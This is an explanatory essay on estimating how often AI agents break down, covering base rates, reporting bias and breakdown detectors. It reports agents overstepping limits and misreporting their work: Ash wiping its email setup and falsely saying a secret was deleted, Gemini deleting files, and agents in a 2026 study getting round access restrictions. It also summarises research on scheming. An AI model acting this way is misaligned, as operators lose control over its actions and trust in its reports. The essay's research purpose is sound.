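# Anecdotes and base rates in reports of AI agent breakdowns

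## What agent breakdowns are and how their frequency can be expressed

An AI agent is a computer program in which a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, works through a task on its own. It chooses an action, reads the result and chooses the next one. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and do research, and some leave them running for hours or weeks. Sometimes an agent goes wrong in a way that looks oddly human, such as claiming to be a person or filling its log with despair over its own mistakes. People share these transcripts widely because they are funny or unsettling. It is harder to establish how often such breakdowns happen, because the answer depends on what one counts and what one divides that count by.

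### How an agent works

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop that runs Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program first assembles a prompt containing standing instructions, a list of tools the model may use and the user's request. It sends the prompt to the model, which replies with either a final answer or a request to use a tool, for instance to run a command. If the reply is a tool request, the program runs the tool, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the extended prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model gives a final answer to the user. Each pass through the loop is a step.

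The software around the model, called the scaffold (or harness), supplies the prompt, tools, memory and stopping rules. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and the scaffold together. A breakdown rate therefore applies to that combination, and the same model may well have a different rate in a different scaffold.

A run is one execution of an agent from start to stop. Researchers also call it a trial, an episode or a rollout, and they call the full record of it a transcript or trace. A run can involve millions of tokens, the words or pieces of words in which language models read and write text. The model in this loop starts every step afresh, so the program has to send it the history again each time. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, the model reads 1,000 tokens on the first call, 2,000 on the second, and a total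 of 1,000 × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 after *n* steps. That total is about 5 million tokens after 100 steps and about 20 million after 200, although the agent has gathered only 200,000 tokens of new text in those 200 steps. Providers can reuse earlier computation on the unchanged part of the prompt, which lowers the price, but the model still works from the whole history.

A model can take in only so much text at once, so some scaffolds replace old history with a summary and others drop it. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson had agents run a simulated vending-machine business and passed along only the last 30,000 tokens at each step. Runs lasted up to 2,000 messages, and the model wrote about half of them. A thousand calls at 30,000 tokens each would use 30 million tokens, and most runs used around 25 million over five to ten hours. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026), Bai,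 Huang and colleagues report that coding agents use about 1,200 times as many tokens on an average task as a multi-turn chat about code.

The loop affects cost, and it also plausibly explains why a breakdown can last for hundreds of messages. Whatever the model writes at one step becomes part of its input at the next, so an outburst stays in its context. A person might close the chat window, but many scaffolds send a reminder to continue.

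### Identity crises, distress spirals and plain failure

In an identity crisis, an agent is mistaken about what it is and may claim to have a body, a human past or some other role. In the best-known case, from Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a Claude model running a small shop in the company's office announced that it would deliver products "in person", wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

A distress spiral is despairing, panicked or self-condemning language that reinforces itself over successive steps. In 2025 Google's Gemini repeatedly failed to fix a coding bug and wrote that it was about to have a mental breakdown. It called itself a disgrace to its profession, then to its species, then to all possible and impossible universes. It ended by repeating "I am a disgrace" 86 times, as PC Gamer reported in *Google's Gemini AI tells a Redditor it's cautiously optimistic*.

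A spiral differs from a single "sorry" because it escalates. *Gemma Needs Help* (Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders, 2026) scores negative emotional language from 0 to 10, and the low end of the scale includes apologies that any polite assistant might produce, which nobody would want to call breakdowns. The case definition, the written rule for what counts as a breakdown, sets the exact threshold.

Both kinds of breakdown differ from ordinary task failure, which is far more common and mostly mundane. The Project Vend agent sold metal cubes at a loss and for a while told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. It had made up the account, but it was not confused about what it was. One of Backlund and Petersson's agents, which used OpenAI's o3-mini model, began writing its tool calls as plain text instead of making them, and continued for about 1,300 messages until the simulation ended.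 The run failed, but the agent's tone in the published excerpt is calm.

An agent that breaks down can still get some work done. Another agent in the same benchmark, with Gemini 2.0 Flash as its model, begged for something to do to save it from "existential dread". Later it noticed that its goods had arrived after all, restocked the machine and made some sales. Since agents can also fail without breaking down, a failure rate cannot be used as a breakdown rate.

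### What a rate needs

Three breakdowns are a lot in ten runs but very few in ten million. A rate therefore needs a numerator, the number of events or affected units, and a denominator, called exposure, which is the amount of operation in which someone looked for them. Incidence is the number of new breakdowns divided by exposure. A rate also needs a stated population of runs, meaning which agents, on which tasks, over which period, and this is the part people most often leave out. A company can learn very little about the agents on its refund desk from a figure for coding agents stuck on hard bugs.

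Epidemiologists long ago solved most of the problems of expressing frequency for diseases. EUPATI's *Incidence*, a lesson from a European training programme for patients, asks whether a claimed 2% risk of dying from open-heart surgery applies to the first day, the first week or longer. The figure has no clear meaning without a period. The claim that 2% of runs break down has the same problem, since a run may last ten minutes or ten days.

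The usual remedy is to divide the number of breakdowns by the time observed. In medicine the unit is the person-year, and EUPATI explains that ten people followed for one year contribute as much as one person followed for ten. Agent-hours work the same way, so ten agents running for one hour and one agent running for ten hours both count as ten agent-hours. This assumes that every hour is alike, which may not hold if trouble builds up late in a run.

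Breakdown frequency can be expressed per hour, day, token or step, but each unit has drawbacks. An agent can take more steps in an hour on faster hardware. In a simulation, five to ten hours of real time can cover months of simulated business, so "per day" could refer to real or simulated days. Token counts are less precise than they look because most of the tokens are earlier history that the model is processing again. The number of steps is closer to the number of chances an agent had to go wrong, although one step may be a one-line command and another a long stretch of reasoning.

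Counting runs is the simplest way to express frequency and perhaps the roughest, because runs vary in size. Bai and colleagues found that two runs on the same task can differ by up to 30 times in total tokens, though on average the most expensive of four runs cost about twice as much as the cheapest. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), cutting a full task specification down to a plain description of the problem raised token use by 29.7%.

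Run length is also related to failure. Bai and colleagues found that models generally used more tokens on tasks that every model failed than on tasks that every model solved, and that runs that used more tokens contained more repeated viewing and editing of the same files. This suggests that agents keep working when they are stuck. If repeated failure helps to set off distress spirals, the longest runs are the most likely to contain one, and a study that samples mostly short, successful runs will find few.

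### One log, four answers

An invented example shows how much the choice of measure matters. Four agents, each a different pairing of model and scaffold, complete ten runs in total. Every run lasts ten hours and produces 2,000 messages, for a total of 100 agent-hours and 20,000 messages. Agent A has one breakdown, which starts six hours into a run and covers 50 messages. Agent B has two breakdowns in a single run. The first starts after four hours and covers 50 messages, and the second starts after eight hours and covers 100. Agents C and D have none.

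| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of runs with at least one breakdown | 2 of 10 runs | 20% |
| Breakdowns per agent-hour | 3 in 100 hours | 3 per 100 hours |
| Share of all messages affected | 200 of 20,000 messages | 1% |
| Share of agents ever affected | 2 of 4 agents | 50% |

All four figures are correct, so someone could truthfully quote 1% to play the problem down or 50% to raise an alarm.

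The share of runs with at least one breakdown estimates how likely an agent is to have trouble before it finishes a job. But it counts a run with one breakdown the same as a run with ten, and it tends to rise with the length of the runs. Medical researchers often make the same simplification. *Clinical trials to estimate the efficacy of preventive interventions against malaria* reviews vaccine trials in which the main measure used only each child's first episode and stopped counting the child's time at risk there. Applied to the invented log, this method gives two first breakdowns in 90 hours (six from agent A's affected run, four from agent B's, and 80 from the eight clean runs), or about 2.2 per 100 hours.

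Counting only first events can leave out many repeats. In *Long-Term Morbidity and Mortality after First and Recurrent Cardiovascular Events*, 520 patients had 812 events, and 184 of them had two or more. Breakdowns per agent-hour include the repeats and allow a fairer comparison between short and long runs, but someone has to decide when one breakdown ends and the next begins. If a reader of the log decides that two of agent B's breakdowns were one breakdown with a calm spell in the middle, the incidence drops from 3 to 2 per 100 hours, while the share of runs with a breakdown stays at 20%.

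The share of messages is closer to what epidemiologists call prevalence, the proportion of a population that has a condition at a given time. Prevalence depends on both how often new cases arise and how long they last. If agent B's second breakdown had lasted until the end of its run, it would have covered 400 messages instead of 100, and the share of messages would have risen from 1% to 2.5%, with no change to the other figures in the table. The share of messages will usually be the smallest figure, since even a badly affected run contains plenty of normal work. Google told Ars Technica, for *Google Gemini struggles to write code*, that the looping bug affected "less than 1 percent of Gemini traffic". This is roughly the same type of figure, though "traffic" could mean messages, conversations or something else.

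The share of agents ever affected has the opposite defect, because it can only go up as people watch for longer. Suppose an agent has an independent 1% chance of breaking down in each run. The chance of at least one breakdown in *n* runs is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 63% after 100 runs and over 99% after 500. Given enough runs, nearly every agent with any tendency to break down will be counted as affected. Backlund and Petersson's finding that every model they tested had runs that derailed is a measure of this kind, though it covers derailments in general, a wider class than breakdowns, and rests on five runs per model. The finding is useful, but it doesn't show how often to expect a derailment.

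### Why the number matters

Breakdowns cost money for the operator, the business or person that puts an agent to work. Engadget's *Google is fixing a bug* (2025) describes a screenshot in which Gemini calls itself a fool that nobody can trust any more, and reports that it then deleted the code files it had created. Anthropic, writing about its shop, says such behaviour could also distress customers and coworkers, and that several agents built on similar models might go wrong for similar reasons. An operator whose agents work 1,000 hours a day, at the invented rate of 3 breakdowns per 100 hours, should expect 30 a day and staff accordingly. An operator who runs one agent once a month for an important job cares more about the share of runs that break down.

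Researchers want to know whether one model is more stable than another, whether a fix has worked and which conditions trigger breakdowns. To answer these questions, they need to use the same measure throughout. If an engineer halves the length of runs, the share of runs with a breakdown will probably fall even if the agent still breaks down as often per hour, and researchers could easily mistake the drop for an improvement in the agent.

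Some people also want to know whether the language reflects anything internal. Logan Kilpatrick of Google called the Gemini episodes an "annoying infinite looping bug" and added that Gemini was not having that bad a day. Soligo and colleagues are more guarded, writing that if distress-like outputs reflect genuine internal states, reducing them could become a moral duty. Someone who takes that possibility seriously will care about how long the episodes last as well as how many there are, so the share of messages or the total hours affected will interest them more than the share of runs. Someone who thinks the outputs are only text can treat the same figures as a defect rate. In either case, the figures cover only what agents write, since a transcript records nothing else.

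## Why shared transcripts say little about frequency

Most people know of agent breakdowns from a screenshot or a news story. Somebody chose that transcript from a great many, and the reader sees neither the others nor the reasons for the choice. Estimating a rate from such stories would require knowing how many runs took place, which outsiders rarely know, and how likely a breakdown was to become public, which probably nobody knows.

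### From log to headline

The public hears of a breakdown only if someone reads at least the part of the log that contains it, finds it striking, wants to publish it, and is allowed to. Other people then repeat the story, mostly without having seen the log.

Some breakdowns are more likely than others to appear in shared transcripts. Customers see the odd messages of an agent that chats with them, but an agent that converts files overnight may write pages of despair that nobody opens. Readers also easily overlook mild cases, such as a coding agent whose apologies get slightly longer at each of forty steps. Cases that an employer finds embarrassing or confidential go unshared too. Nobody posts logs of uneventful runs, such as an agent placing a routine stock order, and without those runs there is no denominator for calculating how often breakdowns occur.

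Stories about AI agents lose context when people retell them. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) describes how this happened to a famous story about OpenAI's GPT-4. The model reportedly tried to hire a worker through TaskRabbit, an odd-jobs website, and pretended to be blind so that the worker would solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep programs out of websites. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and that the model could not browse the web, so the researcher did it for the model. OpenAI did not publish the prompts or the transcript, so outsiders cannot check how heavily the researcher hinted. Gemini's self-condemning messages and the wildest traces from Backlund and Petersson's simulation also circulated as short excerpts.

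Repeated coverage also inflates the count. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) analyses all 962 incidents then in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems went wrong, and the 4,743 reports attached to them. That is almost five reports per incident, so someone who counts articles about runaway agents may be counting the same agent five times.

### The chance that a story appears

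Let *p* be the chance that a run contains a breakdown, *q* the chance that a given breakdown becomes a public story, and *N* the number of runs. A run produces a story only if it breaks down and someone publishes the breakdown, which has probability *pq*. It produces no story with probability 1 − *pq*. If the runs are independent, the chance that none of them produces a story is (1 − *pq*)ᴺ, so the chance of at least one story is

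1 − (1 − *pq*)ᴺ.

The value of *q* comes from the steps between log and headline. In an invented case, people read 20% of the logs that contain a breakdown, stop at a quarter of the breakdowns they read, and publish a fifth of those. Then *q* is 0.2 × 0.25 × 0.2, or 1%. With that value and 10 million runs, four different breakdown rates give these results:

| Breakdown rate per run (*p*) | Expected breakdowns | Expected stories (*Npq*) | Chance of at least one story |
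|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 100 | over 99.99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 10 | over 99.99% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 1 | 63% |
| 1 in a million | 10 | 0.1 | 10% |

A story is nearly certain at both of the two highest rates, even though one is ten times the other, so the existence of a story does not help distinguish them. It is some evidence against the lowest rate, because a story is about ten times as likely at 1 in 1,000 as at 1 in a million.

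The number of published stories doesn't show how often agents break down, because it also depends on how many breakdowns people publish. If agents break down in a fraction *p* of *N* runs, and people publish a fraction *q* of those breakdowns, the expected number of stories is *Npq*. In 10 million runs, one would expect ten stories if the breakdown rate is 1 in 10,000 and people publish 1% of breakdowns, but also if the rate is 1 in 1,000 and they publish 0.1%. Even exact counts of stories and runs give only the product of *p* and *q*, so finding *p* requires measuring *q* separately.

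Trends have the same problem. Suppose ten stories appear one year and forty the next. Agents may have become four times as fragile, companies may have run four times as many of them, or the first viral screenshot may have taught people to look for others and post them, which raises *q*. Agents may even have become less fragile, because if *N* grows eightfold while *p* halves, the number of stories still quadruples. TIME reports that incidents in the AI Incident Database rose 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. If AI use also grew by 50% a year, incidents would have risen that much with no change in how often AI goes wrong. TIME cautions that crowd-sourced data has limits and that a growing number of mishaps explains only part of the rise.

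The formula also assumes that *q* is the same for every breakdown, which can't be right. Suppose 10% of breakdowns are dramatic, and people publish 10% of the dramatic ones but only 0.1% of the rest. Out of 10,000 breakdowns, they would publish 100 of the 1,000 dramatic ones and 9 of the other 9,000. About 92% of published breakdowns would then be dramatic, compared with 10% of all breakdowns.

A reader of those 109 stories would misjudge how often breakdowns happen. If dramatic breakdowns last longer than dull ones or have different triggers, the reader would also misjudge how long breakdowns usually last and what triggers them. An engineer who builds a detector from famous transcripts will tune it to the dramatic tenth of breakdowns.

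### One agent, one month

The shopkeeper in the blue blazer is a good case for tracing how a story spreads beyond the original log, because Anthropic published a long account of it that included the company's own reservations. The shop had a single agent, nicknamed Claudius, which ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and worked for about a month in the spring of 2025. Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI agents, was Anthropic's partner in the experiment and restocked the shelves.

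On the afternoon of 31 March, the agent hallucinated a conversation about restocking with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs, where no such person worked. When a real employee pointed this out, the agent's replies turned hostile and it threatened to find another restocking service. Overnight it claimed to have signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in *The Simpsons*. The next morning it promised to deliver goods while wearing a blazer and tie. When staff objected that a language model cannot wear clothes, it tried to send a series of emails to Anthropic's security team. It then noticed that the date was 1 April. Its notes now described a meeting with security that never took place. According to the notes, security had told the agent that someone had modified it to believe it was a person, as an April Fool's joke. The agent gave staff this explanation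 and went back to running the shop.

Anthropic writes that it does not understand what triggered the episode or how the agent recovered. It says that misleading parts of the setup may have confused the agent. For instance, the agent's instructions said it communicated with customers by email, when it used Slack, a workplace chat program. The company declines to conclude "based on this one example" that the economy will fill up with agents in identity crises. It draws a weaker conclusion that one case can support, which is that models can be unpredictable over long stretches of work and that the problem needs research before many businesses depend on such agents.

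One episode in one agent-month is weak evidence of how often such episodes happen. If they occur at a constant average rate, the standard 95% interval for a single observed event runs from about 0.025 to 5.6 a month, or from one in a little over three years to more than one a week. The interval is valid only if someone chose the month before knowing what would happen in it. If a hundred firms had run similar shops and the public had heard only about this one, the fair denominator would be a hundred agent-months. Anthropic set the project up as an experiment and reported plenty of mundane results, so it might well have published a quiet month too, but fewer people would have shared that report.

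The retellings changed the story in small ways. Engadget's *Anthropic's Claude stocked a fridge with metal cubes* kept Anthropic's reservation but reported that the agent "repeatedly contacted building security". By Anthropic's account, the agent tried to send emails, but its email tool could not send real ones, so security probably never heard from it. A member of the ACRL Artificial Intelligence Interest Group, a librarians' forum, wrote that the agent had called security on other employees, which is not in Anthropic's account. VentureBeat wrote that the AI gaslighted itself "back to functionality", as though someone had explained the recovery. The Museum of Failure wrote on its *Anthropic Project Vend* page that the crisis came "as its profits plummeted", which readers will naturally take to mean that the losses caused it. Anyone who used such sources to study triggers would wrongly record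 this case under "financial pressure".

In December 2025 Anthropic reported on a second phase, with newer models (Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5), better tools, revised instructions and shops in San Francisco, New York and London. The company describes no second episode in which an agent mistook itself for a human. This does not establish that the newer models no longer make this mistake, because Anthropic does not claim to have searched the logs for such episodes and gives no total of agent-hours. Even a real drop could be due to the models, the tools or the instructions, since all three changed over the same period.

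In the second phase, staff sometimes arrived in the morning to find that Claudius and its chief executive, another agent installed by Anthropic, had spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic eventually stopped this with firmer prompting. The published messages are euphoric, and neither agent claims to be human, so they show neither a distress spiral nor an identity crisis. The word "sometimes" is the only indication of how often this happened. Most of Anthropic's text is about pricing, tools, procedures and customers who tried to cheat the shop, but The Decoder put the night-time messages in its headline, *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*.

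Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told Fortune (2026) that six months in, the machine was doing so well "that it started to become a bit boring". He was talking about the business, which he has an interest in, so his remark doesn't measure breakdowns, but it suggests why quiet months go largely unreported. A week of ordinary drink sales isn't news, but it must be included when calculating a breakdown rate. Fortune also describes the original premise as a business with "no human input", whereas Anthropic wrote that even in the second phase the agents needed a great deal of human support. That support matters for a breakdown rate because a person who steps in early may prevent a breakdown or shorten it.

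### Breakdowns that nobody hears of

Dramatic stories make breakdowns look more common and more spectacular than they are, but readers can just as easily underestimate how common they are. If people publish 1% of breakdowns, a reader who assumes the published stories are all of them will miss the other 99%.

Unread logs are probably the largest gap. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers a small operation of seven vending machines with more than 500 users. Staff could still check almost every customer conversation by hand, but they could not keep up with the agents' reasoning, tool calls and messages to each other, so they gave much of the reading to language models. Some of these overseers work in real time and, to save money, see only a short window of messages. A second check later covers longer chunks of the history. Andon Labs concedes that the real-time overseers lack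 context, and a spiral that builds over hundreds of messages might look unremarkable in any one window. The overseers also have instructions to look for misalignment and obviously harmful content, so they may not flag an agent that despairs quietly.

Some of the text a model generates never reaches a log. Andon Labs found that certain models reason internally and output only tool calls, so it tells them to write a summary of their reasoning. An overseer can read the summary but not the reasoning itself, so nobody would know if a model's private reasoning turned desperate while its tool calls stayed normal.

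In one case from the same report, customers were asking for refunds, which the Andon Labs team handled by hand, and the team was slow to respond. The agent acting as chief executive, running on Claude Sonnet 4, filled its reasoning with capital letters about a payment "apocalypse" and the annihilation of its empire. It also created many pointless notes and tasks in the same style. This fits the description of a distress spiral quite well. Customers could not see the agent's reasoning, so the outburst would probably have stayed hidden if Andon Labs had not published it. Andon Labs calls the trace one of many similar ones from that crisis but gives no count, so a reader cannot tell whether "many" means ten or a thousand, or how many other weeks passed without anything like it.

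Andon Labs tests agents for a living and has more reason to publish what goes wrong than a bank or a software firm does. The AI Incident Database began recording official responses from the developers and operators of AI systems, but *From Incidents to Insights* reports that it received very few. A company's silence is therefore weak evidence that its agents are stable.

### Counting reports instead of events

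Drug regulators have faced this problem for decades. Doctors and patients can report suspected side effects of a medicine, but many effects go unreported, and the number of reports depends partly on how unusual the effect looks, how new the drug is and whether newspapers have written about it. Regulators use the reports to spot possible problems. To find out how often an effect occurs, researchers use trials or medical records, where they can count both the people who took the drug and those who had the effect.

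Sales figures give a rough idea of how many people take a drug, but there is no comparable public figure for agent runs, so the denominator is harder to estimate. However, an agent's scaffold can save the transcript of every run, whereas a patient's headache leaves no record unless someone writes it down. An operator who kept the transcripts could go back and count the failures.

The AI Incident Database is the nearest thing AI has to a side-effect register. Anyone can submit an incident, and the site asks people to do so when in doubt. Its leaderboard shows how much the total depends on who collects the incidents. One editor, Daniel Atherton, has contributed 902 new incidents, compared with 156 from all anonymous contributors combined and 93 from the next named person. If Atherton took a year off, the number of recorded incidents would probably fall even though AI systems had become no safer.

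An analysis on the AI Incident Database's own site lists "incomplete counts of AI incidents" among the limitations of the data. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies*, a chart of the yearly totals, comes with a warning that the database relies on public media reports and so probably undercounts incidents. The totals for past years also keep changing as editors add old cases, so an apparent rise over time may partly reflect which years the editors have worked through.

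*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) compares the database with the CVE Program, a catalogue that gives each software security flaw a standard identifier so that everyone who writes about it can refer to the same entry. A similar scheme for breakdowns would stop people from counting one agent five times. But it would count only the breakdowns, and calculating their frequency also requires the total number of runs.

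Such registers also collect cases of harm, and many breakdowns do little harm. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a similar monitor. Its entry *AI-Run Vending Machines Suffer Financial Losses and Manipulation in Real-World Trials* (2025) gives financial loss from the agent's pricing and sales decisions as the reason for listing Project Vend. The AI Incident Database's *Andon Labs* page also covers a financial loss, by a Claude-based agent running a vending machine at the Wall Street Journal. An agent that spends a morning talking about its blazer but causes no loss has no obvious place in either collection.

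### What a single case is worth

Summerfield and his colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute make the most developed case against anecdotes. They write about "scheming", in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its makers did not intend, but their argument also applies to breakdowns. They compare research on scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language, when researchers wrote down the most impressive things their animals did. After a chimpanzee called Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird", people took this as evidence of real language, although nobody had worked out how often such combinations would occur by chance.

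Research on ape language collapsed after the psychologist Herb Terrace documented every interaction between a chimpanzee called Nim and his trainers. Reviewing the recordings, he found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it. In one "sentence" of sixteen signs, Nim repeatedly asked for an orange. Terrace reached a different conclusion from his colleagues largely because he had kept recordings of the dull interactions as well.

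Users can cue an agent's behaviour, as a trainer can. A screenshot of a chatbot expressing despair does not show whether the user had spent the previous hour goading it or had told it to act desperate. Even in Project Vend, the customers were Anthropic employees who, according to the company, immediately tried to make the agent misbehave. Summerfield and colleagues consider examples useful for illustrating what a model can do, but they ask researchers to report how often each behaviour occurred and to describe the circumstances clearly.

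A single authentic transcript proves that a behaviour is possible, but not that the agent has a lasting tendency towards it. Summerfield and colleagues consider the objection that one case is enough for someone worried about worst cases, and answer with the example of a tennis player who calls an opponent's good serve out. The player may be a cheat or may have made a single mistake, and only repeated observation can settle which. Whether one case is enough depends on the decision. An operator choosing whether to put a spending limit on an agent needs to know only that it can go badly wrong, but needs a rate to decide how many people should watch a thousand agents.

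A second reply is that researchers should accept weaker evidence when the consequences could be terrible. Summerfield and colleagues respond that people who let the importance of a question affect how they interpret the evidence end up in groupthink. They are right that the stakes shouldn't affect the interpretation, though one can still act on weak evidence while admitting that it is weak. They also concede that models change every few months, so a study with every possible control may come out too late to be much use. A carefully measured breakdown rate for a model that nobody runs any more is mostly of historical interest, so an early report of a single case can be worth having.

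Even rare breakdowns can matter in a large fleet of agents. At a rate of 1 breakdown per million runs, 10 million runs would produce about ten, and one of those may happen at a hospital or a bank. This is a reason to measure the rate, which can't be estimated from one published transcript.

Anthropic worries that agents built on similar models might fail for similar reasons. In an invented example, an operator has 1,000 agents, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking down on a given day. If the agents fail independently, the operator deals with about one breakdown a day. If they only ever fail together, from a shared cause, the operator goes almost three years on average without a breakdown and then loses all 1,000 agents on the same day. The rate per agent-day is the same in both cases, so neither that rate alone nor a story about one agent shows which situation the operator is in.

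Researchers can also collect single cases deliberately, as doctors do in a case series, which describes several patients without a comparison group. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents email accounts, a chat server, file storage and a command line. Twenty researchers tried to break them for two weeks, and the paper presents eleven case studies of what went wrong. In one, someone other than the owner asked an agent called Ash to keep a secret, and then to delete the email that contained it. Ash had no tool for deleting email. Under pressure, it proposed wiping its whole local email setup, got approval and did so. It lost access to its mail and reported that the secret was gone, but the message was still in the mailbox on the provider's website. Ash judged the situation badly and reported the result wrongly, but it was not confused about what it was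 or in despair.

Shapira and colleagues write that their goal was "not to statistically estimate failure rates", since one concrete counterexample is enough to demonstrate a vulnerability. The paper describes eleven failures and five further cases, including attempts that the agents resisted. These counts can't give a meaningful failure rate (eleven out of sixteen would be 69%), because the participants chose their own attacks and the researchers chose which cases to write up. Calculating failures per agent-hour doesn't solve the problem. Six agents running day and night for two weeks make about 2,000 agent-hours, but these agents acted mostly when a person wrote to them, and their scheduled tasks often failed to start. The project's website, also called *Agents of Chaos*, has the full chat logs. Anyone with a clear rule for what to count could go through all of them and calculate a rate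 for these six agents under attack.

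## What counts as a breakdown: definitions, detectors and their errors

Two studies from 2026 counted "meltdowns" in AI agents. In one, the worst-affected model melted down in 19% of its runs on the longest tasks. In the other, agents melted down in 65% of the runs in which they encountered an error such as a missing file. The percentages aren't comparable because the studies counted different events. Neither event is an identity crisis or a distress spiral, and an agent could despair throughout a run without adding to either total.

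### Meltdowns as a mixture of tools

In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) studied how reliably agents finish tasks of increasing length. They wrote 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing. A quarter of the tasks would take a person five minutes at most, and another quarter would take two hours or more. Ten open-weight models attempted each task three times in each of two scaffolds, which produced 23,392 completed runs.

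By a meltdown, Khanal and colleagues mean a change from coherent work to incoherent behaviour, such as looping over the same tool calls, contradicting earlier observations or inventing a tool's output. They detect it with a formula instead of reading the transcripts. A program takes the last five tool calls and calculates their entropy, a standard measure of how widely things are spread over categories:

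*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*

Here *pᵢ* is the share of the five calls that used tool *i*. The entropy *H* is zero if all five calls used the same tool, and it rises as the calls spread over more tools. The program records a meltdown at the first step where *H* is above 1.711 bits and higher than it was five steps earlier.

On the longest tasks, the program flagged 19% of runs by DeepSeek V3, 13% by MiniMax M2.5 and between 0% and 4% by each of the other eight models. These figures come from the simpler of the two scaffolds, where each model had about 300 runs on these tasks, so 19% is roughly 56 runs.

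Five calls can divide among tools in only seven ways, so it is easy to check what the threshold means:

| Calls per tool | Different tools | Entropy (bits) | Above 1.711? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0 | No |
| 4, 1 | 2 | 0.72 | No |
| 3, 2 | 2 | 0.97 | No |
| 3, 1, 1 | 3 | 1.37 | No |
| 2, 2, 1 | 3 | 1.52 | No |
| 2, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 1.92 | Yes |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 5 | 2.32 | Yes |

Five calls cross the threshold only if they use at least four different tools. Any threshold between 1.53 and 1.92 would give the same results, so the three decimal places make no difference.

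This method can miss disorganised tool use and flag sensible work. Khanal and colleagues illustrate disorganised tool use with the sequence read, write, read, search, read, write, but the program would not flag it because its two five-call windows have entropies of 1.37 and 1.52 bits. The program would flag an agent that reads five files in a row, then lists a folder, reads a file, edits it, runs the tests and reads the result, which most programmers would call a sensible way to fix a bug.

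Khanal and colleagues interpret the flagged runs as ambitious strategies that spiral, with the agent "calling the same tool repeatedly with minor argument variants". But repeating one tool lowers entropy, and five calls in a row to the same tool give zero, even if their arguments differ, because the formula doesn't include arguments. The detector therefore misses the behaviour that is supposed to explain its alarms. Exact loops rarely last long, because the scaffold aborts a run that keeps repeating an identical call.

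At least some of the alarms have a simpler explanation. A capable agent on a long task has good reason to search, read, edit and test in quick succession, and a longer run contains more five-call windows in which this can happen. DeepSeek V3 and MiniMax M2.5 also completed the largest share of the work on the longest tasks, which Khanal and colleagues describe as a paradox. Capability can't be the whole explanation, because Kimi K2.5 did almost as well on those tasks and the program flagged only 4% of its runs. Some flagged runs may also contain real confusion, since an agent that has lost track of its task might well jump from tool to tool.

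The paper gives no accuracy figures for the detector, so its error rate is unknown. The table meant to show them is empty, and a note under it defers full hand labelling to future work. The paper also gives two accounts of how the researchers chose the detector's settings. In one, they labelled 50 pilot runs by hand and picked the best settings from entropy thresholds of 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 bits and required rises of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0. In the other, they used an automatic calibration on 1,590 runs of short tasks, which set the threshold at 1.711 and the required rise at zero. Neither value is among the candidates in the first account, so the published settings must come from the automatic calibration.

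The 19% is best read as the share of runs in which the variety of an agent's tool use, measured as entropy, rose above a threshold. It can't be a rate of distress, because the program doesn't analyze what the agent writes. It would not flag Gemini's 86 repetitions of "I am a disgrace", which involved no tool calls. Nor would it flag an agent that tells customers about its blazer through a single messaging tool, because using only one tool gives an entropy of zero.

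### Meltdowns as unsafe behaviour

*Agent Meltdowns* (Jha, Triedman and colleagues, 2026) defines a meltdown as unsafe or harmful behaviour in response to an ordinary error, with no attacker involved. The agents in the study searched files and websites beyond the task, got round access restrictions, contacted strangers or misreported what they had done. The researchers gave them simple requests, such as summarising a file, and introduced one of seven kinds of error, for example a missing file or a website that refused further requests. Each task with an error had a matching version without one. The tests covered eight models and four scaffolds.

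A language model labelled each transcript against a list of 13 behaviours and graded the severity of each behaviour as low, medium or high. At least one medium or high behaviour appeared in 1,244 of the 1,920 runs with errors, or 64.8%. Another 80 runs, added later with Claude Opus 4.8, brought the total to 1,297 of 2,000, almost the same share.

Meltdowns were much rarer in runs without errors. In 406 successful error-free runs, the labelling model found two low-severity behaviours, one medium and none high. By the same standard, at most one of these runs (about 0.25%) had a meltdown. This is good evidence that the errors caused the behaviour, although it leaves out error-free runs in which the agent failed.

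The 64.8% is a conditional rate, the share of runs that go wrong when the agent meets such an error. To turn it into an overall rate, an operator would need to know how often agents meet these errors. If 5% of runs included one, the overall rate would be about 3.5% (0.05 × 64.8% plus 0.95 × 0.25%). The rate also varied with the type of error. It was 10.6% when a piece of software was missing and 91.7% when a website limited the number of requests. Missing web pages accounted for 840 of the 1,920 runs, and a different mix of errors would have changed the 64.8%.

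The 13 behaviours concern access, privacy, security and honesty, so they don't measure distress. An agent could show all of them while sounding cheerful, and an agent that despaired over a missing file and then stopped would count as safe. Jha and colleagues use "spiraling meltdowns" to mean runs in which one unsafe action leads to another, not distress spirals, in which the agent's language escalates. The affected runs had about two medium or high behaviours each.

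Four invented runs show how little the definitions overlap:

| What the agent does | Khanal and colleagues' detector | Jha and colleagues' list | Breakdown? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads five files, then lists, reads, edits, tests and reads | Meltdown | Nothing | No |
| Calmly gets round an access restriction, using one tool throughout | Nothing | Meltdown | No |
| Writes page after page about its own worthlessness | Nothing | Nothing | Distress spiral |
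| Tells several customers that it is wearing a blazer | Nothing | Nothing | Identity crisis |

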